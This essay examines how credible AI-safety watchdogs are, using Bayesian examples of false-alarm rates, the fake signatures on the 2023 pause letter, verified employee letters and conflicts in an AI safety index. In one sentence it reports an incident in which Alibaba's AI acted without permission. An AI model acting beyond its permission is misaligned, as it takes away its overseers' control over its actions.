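When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, hardly anyone outside the company could check the accusation, so most readers had to decide how much to trust the accuser. Credibility here means how much an accusation should shift a reader's belief that the company did something wrong.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has broken a promise, and then a watchdog objects. This watchdog objects to 90% of real breaches, but also to 20% of cases in which the company did nothing wrong. Out of 100 such cases, 30 are breaches, and the watchdog objects to 27 of them. It also objects to 14 of the 70 innocent cases. The chance that the objection is right is therefore:

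27 ÷ (27 + 14) ≈ 66%

Now suppose the watchdog catches just as many breaches but also objects to 80% of innocent cases, which is 56 of the 70:

27 ÷ (27 + 56) ≈ 33%

The reader learns almost nothing from this watchdog's complaint, because it complains nearly every time. The table also includes a group that complains only when it is almost sure.

| Watchdog | Objects to breaches | Objects to innocent cases | Reader's belief after an objection | Reader's belief after silence |
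|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| Constant critic | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Very cautious | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

The cautious group's accusations are the most convincing, but it misses half of the breaches. A company gains most from satisfying the careful watchdog, because the absence of an accusation from that watchdog is almost enough to clear the company.

In the earlier example of a campaign's threat, the audience had a 20% chance of noticing the campaign and could cost the company $40 million. If the audience reacts in proportion to how much its suspicion grows, an objection from the careful watchdog adds 0.2 × 0.36 × $40 million, or about $2.9 million, to the company's expected loss. An objection from the constant critic adds about $200,000.

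A second accuser should make a reader more confident that an accusation is true only if it has investigated independently. If an equally careful group objects based on separate evidence, the reader's belief should rise from 66% to 90%, but it should stay at 66% if the group merely repeats the first accusation.

Nobody appears to have published these rates for any AI watchdog. Calculating them requires establishing which accusations were true, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is still unresolved. Readers have to guess from clues such as the accuser's expertise and funding.

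### What makes people believe a critic

Expert critics should miss fewer real breaches and raise fewer false alarms. Independence mainly reduces false alarms, because an independent critic gains less from finding fault. People who speak against their own interest can be even more convincing. Suppose an engineer who owns shares in the company objects to only 30% of real breaches and 2% of innocent cases. If a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance of a breach, an objection from that engineer should raise the estimate to about 87%, even though the engineer usually keeps quiet.

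There is much less evidence on what actually persuades readers than on what should persuade a careful one, and it comes from outside AI. Campaign groups seem to start with an advantage. Grappi (2024) cites earlier research in which the public trusted non-governmental organisations (NGOs) twice as much as corporations. The paper's own three experiments examine how a company's apology can backfire after an NGO exposes its misconduct.

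A group's credibility also depends on who speaks for it. *The Messenger Matters* describes an online survey about environmental non-profits that examined how a group's public face and the reader's worldview together affect trust in its information. If the same is true of AI, the same watchdog, with the same record for accuracy, may be credible to one audience and not to another.

Companies can also improve their own credibility. In one experiment, people read an "About Us" page from an invented drug company that a whistleblower had accused of misconduct. Language designed to build trust indirectly made the company's denial more believable. In experiments on environmental marketing, consumers thought worse of a brand when specific evidence contradicted a specific claim. This gives campaigners a reason to quote a company's exact promise.

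These studies measured opinions, but *The value of NGO activism* summarises research on what companies did after NGOs accused them of exaggerating their environmental or social record. Share prices fell by up to 0.9% when an influential group made an allegation about an environmental issue that mattered to the company's finances. Influential groups were also more likely to get a press response, though they didn't get significantly more media coverage. Only 10% of companies responded in the press, and 4% conceded.

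After allegations about their climate claims, companies cut emissions from their own operations by 12% and from the energy they bought by 10%. But emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and from the use of their products rose and offset the cuts. These figures don't show that credible groups got companies to change more than other groups did. Influence is also a poor measure of credibility, because a group can be influential simply by being large.

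No published study appears to have measured whether a more credible AI letter, tracker or scorecard changes a company's behaviour more than a less credible one. The AI episodes can show how campaigners gained or lost trust, but not how much this affected the companies' behaviour.

### How the pause letter lost trust

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had fake signatures before its press embargo ended. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Sam Altman and Bill Gates were listed near the top, and Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, confirmed that both signatures were fake. Altman's signature, if real, would have been the most valuable on the list, since he would have been asking his own company to stop. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that people had also signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping,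 and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute removed the false names and stopped displaying new ones while it checked them.

Some real signatories were only half convinced. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed and then tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Elon Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). Signing an open letter takes very little effort, so even a genuine signature is weak evidence that the person expects or wants exactly what the letter requests.

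The institute also lost the support of researchers it had cited. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had objected. Three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, had studied how existing AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. She pointed out that AI didn't need human-level intelligence to worsen those threats.

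Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing researchers meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That rule is fair, but it doesn't answer Bender's objection. The sentence concerned AI with "human-competitive intelligence", while Bender said her paper was about existing models and the companies and institutions that used them, not about AI that was too powerful.

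The letter cited 12 pieces of research, and not all of the researchers it cited objected. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, told Reuters that he stood by the letter's contents. But the institute could have avoided much of the dispute by showing the researchers the sentence first.

Musk's role also raised the suspicion that the letter served his business interests. He had given the institute $10 million in 2015, and his foundation was still a major donor in 2023. By July he had announced his own AI company, xAI, which he said would help prevent human extinction, according to Fortune (2023). A pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given a new company time to catch up. Tegmark called this suspicion "hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

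Tegmark may well have been right, since many signatories had no company to protect. Musk's interest is a good reason to discount his signature, because he might have signed whether or not a pause was needed, but it is a much weaker reason to discount Yoshua Bengio's. Yet journalists wrote about the letter's donors and fake names when they could have been asking why OpenAI wouldn't pause.

The damage to the letter's credibility probably didn't decide the outcome. Even if everyone had believed the letter, a six-month pause would have hurt a leading company far more than bad publicity could. Credibility matters more when the demand is small enough that bad publicity could persuade a company to meet it.

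### Letters from inside the companies

Later organisers checked names more carefully. The Center for AI Safety built a system to verify signatories by email before publishing its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Checking took time, so the center added some names only after the launch.

Verification mattered even more for *Pacing the Frontier*, because it was newsworthy only if its signatories really worked at AI companies. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) described 1,273 "verified signatories", and the *Pacing the Frontier* website shows where they work.

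Verification also allows people to sign anonymously. On the first day, 24% of the signatories were listed only as "Anonymous" with their employer's name. Readers have to trust the organisers' verification of these signatories, who also risk less than colleagues who sign openly, though they may include people with the most to lose. Mowshowitz quotes Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, as saying that Roon signed under a real name, but the organisers replaced it with the pseudonym because they thought that was "cooler".

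The organisers of the February 2026 letter on military AI also verified signatures and allowed anonymity. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they said they had no affiliation with any AI company or political group. This statement did not identify who was behind the letter.

It is harder to decide whether the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* spoke against their own interest. Many could lose money if their companies slowed down. But critics see such letters as an attempt by big companies to keep smaller ones out, though The Next Web noted that nobody had proved this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that agreement among staff at bitter rivals was "striking". Their agreement makes it less likely that one company was seeking an advantage over the others, but the big companies could still all benefit. An ordinary engineer's signature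 may therefore be better evidence of real worry than a chief executive's.

### When the grader also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and also grades the companies trying to build it. Two of the 37 indicators in its AI Safety Index combine these roles. One is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, which the institute introduced, as the AI Safety Newsletter reported. The other is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

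The survey indicator is fairly easy to defend, because the Future of Life Institute publishes the answers and outsiders learn from them. The endorsement indicator is a poor measure of how safely a company behaves. The institute argues that people who sign commit themselves publicly to restraint, but a company's position on a ban doesn't determine how well it tests its models. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only head of a graded company to have signed, yet Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F in three of the six domains.

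These two indicators probably have little effect on most grades. Both are among ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If the reviewers gave all ten equal weight, each indicator would count for a sixtieth of the total. A company that went from an F (0) to an A (4.0) on both would gain:

2 × 4.0 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.13 points

That is too little to change the order of the top three. But Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, and it finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The institute's own campaign could therefore have decided fifth place. Outsiders can't check this because the individual grades are confidential.

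The institute has a reasonable defence of the index as a whole. Seven outside experts award the grades, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes the evidence it gave them on each company, so a company can point to a specific mistake. It also kept all but two of the current indicators from the previous edition, which makes it harder to argue that it chose them to embarrass a company. xAI got an F, which would be unlikely if the institute were protecting Musk's interests.

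This is a better defense of the grading than of the choice of questions, because the institute's staff select the indicators and collect the evidence before the reviewers see either. Two of the reviewers also founded AI non-profits. David Krueger started Evitable, and Sneha Revanur started Encode, an advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Revanur may have graded OpenAI fairly, and people who know enough to judge these companies often have strong views about them. But OpenAI could reasonably complain if it couldn't find out whether her grades were unusually low.

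The institute could fix the clearest problem by reporting endorsements separately and leaving them out of the grade. Companies would have slightly less incentive to sign, but critics could no longer say that the institute grades companies on whether they agree with it.

### What it costs to be believed

Saving dated copies of sources takes little effort and makes an accusation much easier to check. The institute, for example, links to an archived copy of the leaderboard it used to choose companies for the index. Someone also saved the list of *Pacing the Frontier* signatories on its first day, so readers can tell early supporters from people who joined once it was popular. Leaked documents need more care, because small details in them can identify the leaker.

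Asking a company for its side before publishing takes longer, but it should reduce false alarms. Suppose it halves the careful watchdog's false alarms, from 20% to 10% of innocent cases. An objection would then raise the reader's belief in a breach to 79% instead of 66%. Even if companies also talked the watchdog out of some valid complaints, so that it caught only 80% of breaches, the reader's belief would still rise to 77%. The company may use the extra time to prepare its publicity, or to publish the missing document, which would weaken the story but should please a campaigner who wanted the document.

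The placement of the company's answer also matters. Fortune's article on GPT-5.3-Codex already included OpenAI's denial, but on the day of publication the magazine moved the denial higher and changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation. A dated note at the end of the article explains the changes. The allegation stayed in the article, but people who read only the headline now learned that OpenAI disputed it.

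Openly correcting a small error, with a date, gives readers more reason to trust the rest of the work, though opponents can quote the correction to dismiss it. Reuters, for example, had called Musk's foundation the primary donor to the Future of Life Institute, then corrected this to "a major" donor and explained the change at the top of the story. Campaigners who criticise companies for quietly editing their policies also risk their own credibility if they quietly edit what they publish.

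The Foundation Model Transparency Index handled a possible conflict of interest in a similar way. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the results came out. According to a footnote on the first page, the team had finalised every score before then, Klyman took no further part, and his colleague Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Wan and colleagues gave Google 41 points, six fewer than the year before, which shows no obvious sign of favouritism. The footnote doesn't mention when Klyman and Google began discussing the job, which would have been more useful than his start date. Bommasani was independent of Klyman but, as another lead author, not of the project. Even so, the footnote gives readers enough information to raise both concerns.

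A watchdog that never gives credit starts to look like the constant critic in the table. The AI Safety Index reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" an incident in which its AI acted without permission, although the company's overall grade was a D-. But companies can use praise in their advertising, and one concern in the index was "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than others when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. Praise for a specific action is harder to misuse in this way than praise for the company as a whole.

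OpenAI justified its subpoenas partly by saying that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding. A complete list of donors would have weakened that argument, but it might also have exposed them to pressure from the company, and some would probably have stopped giving. Disclosure also doesn't remove a donor's interest in the outcome. Readers knew that Musk's foundation funded the Future of Life Institute, and many trusted the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development less because of it.

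### Whether access softens criticism

Campaigners need a company's cooperation to check facts, interview its staff or get answers to a survey. To keep that cooperation, they may be tempted to criticise the company less.

The scores are consistent with this worry. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey have the five highest scores in its index. On the Transparency Index, companies that engaged more with the researchers also scored considerably higher. But there are more innocent explanations. Companies that answer questions give raters more evidence, and the most responsible companies may be the most willing to answer. Companies also earn points on a transparency index by providing information.

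The reviewers' comments are better evidence because they sharply criticise companies that cooperated. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another called its plan for preventing a loss of control "sensible but entirely inadequate". It probably helps that outside experts award the grades while the institute's staff deal with the companies, so the experts don't have to ask the companies to cooperate again the following year.

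*Pacing the Frontier* gives the objection more support. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and the petition asked nothing of the company. The February letter, whose organisers said they had no company ties, asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands. The comparison is far from conclusive because the letters had different aims, but readers should know when the target of a letter has helped to write it.

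Financial ties are a stronger reason for doubt than friendly contact. The index's reviewers warned that developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay some of the outside experts who test their models, which limits those experts' independence. The institute now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to each evaluator, and whether any evaluator depends on them commercially. Campaign groups could publish the same information about themselves.

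A group that refused all contact with companies would also lose the information they disclose when asked. OpenAI's admission about late outside testing, for example, came from its answers to the institute's survey. A group can protect itself by agreeing in advance that a company may correct facts but can't veto conclusions, and by publishing that agreement. Some companies will refuse those terms, and the group will then have to rely on public documents, as raters already do for companies that don't reply.
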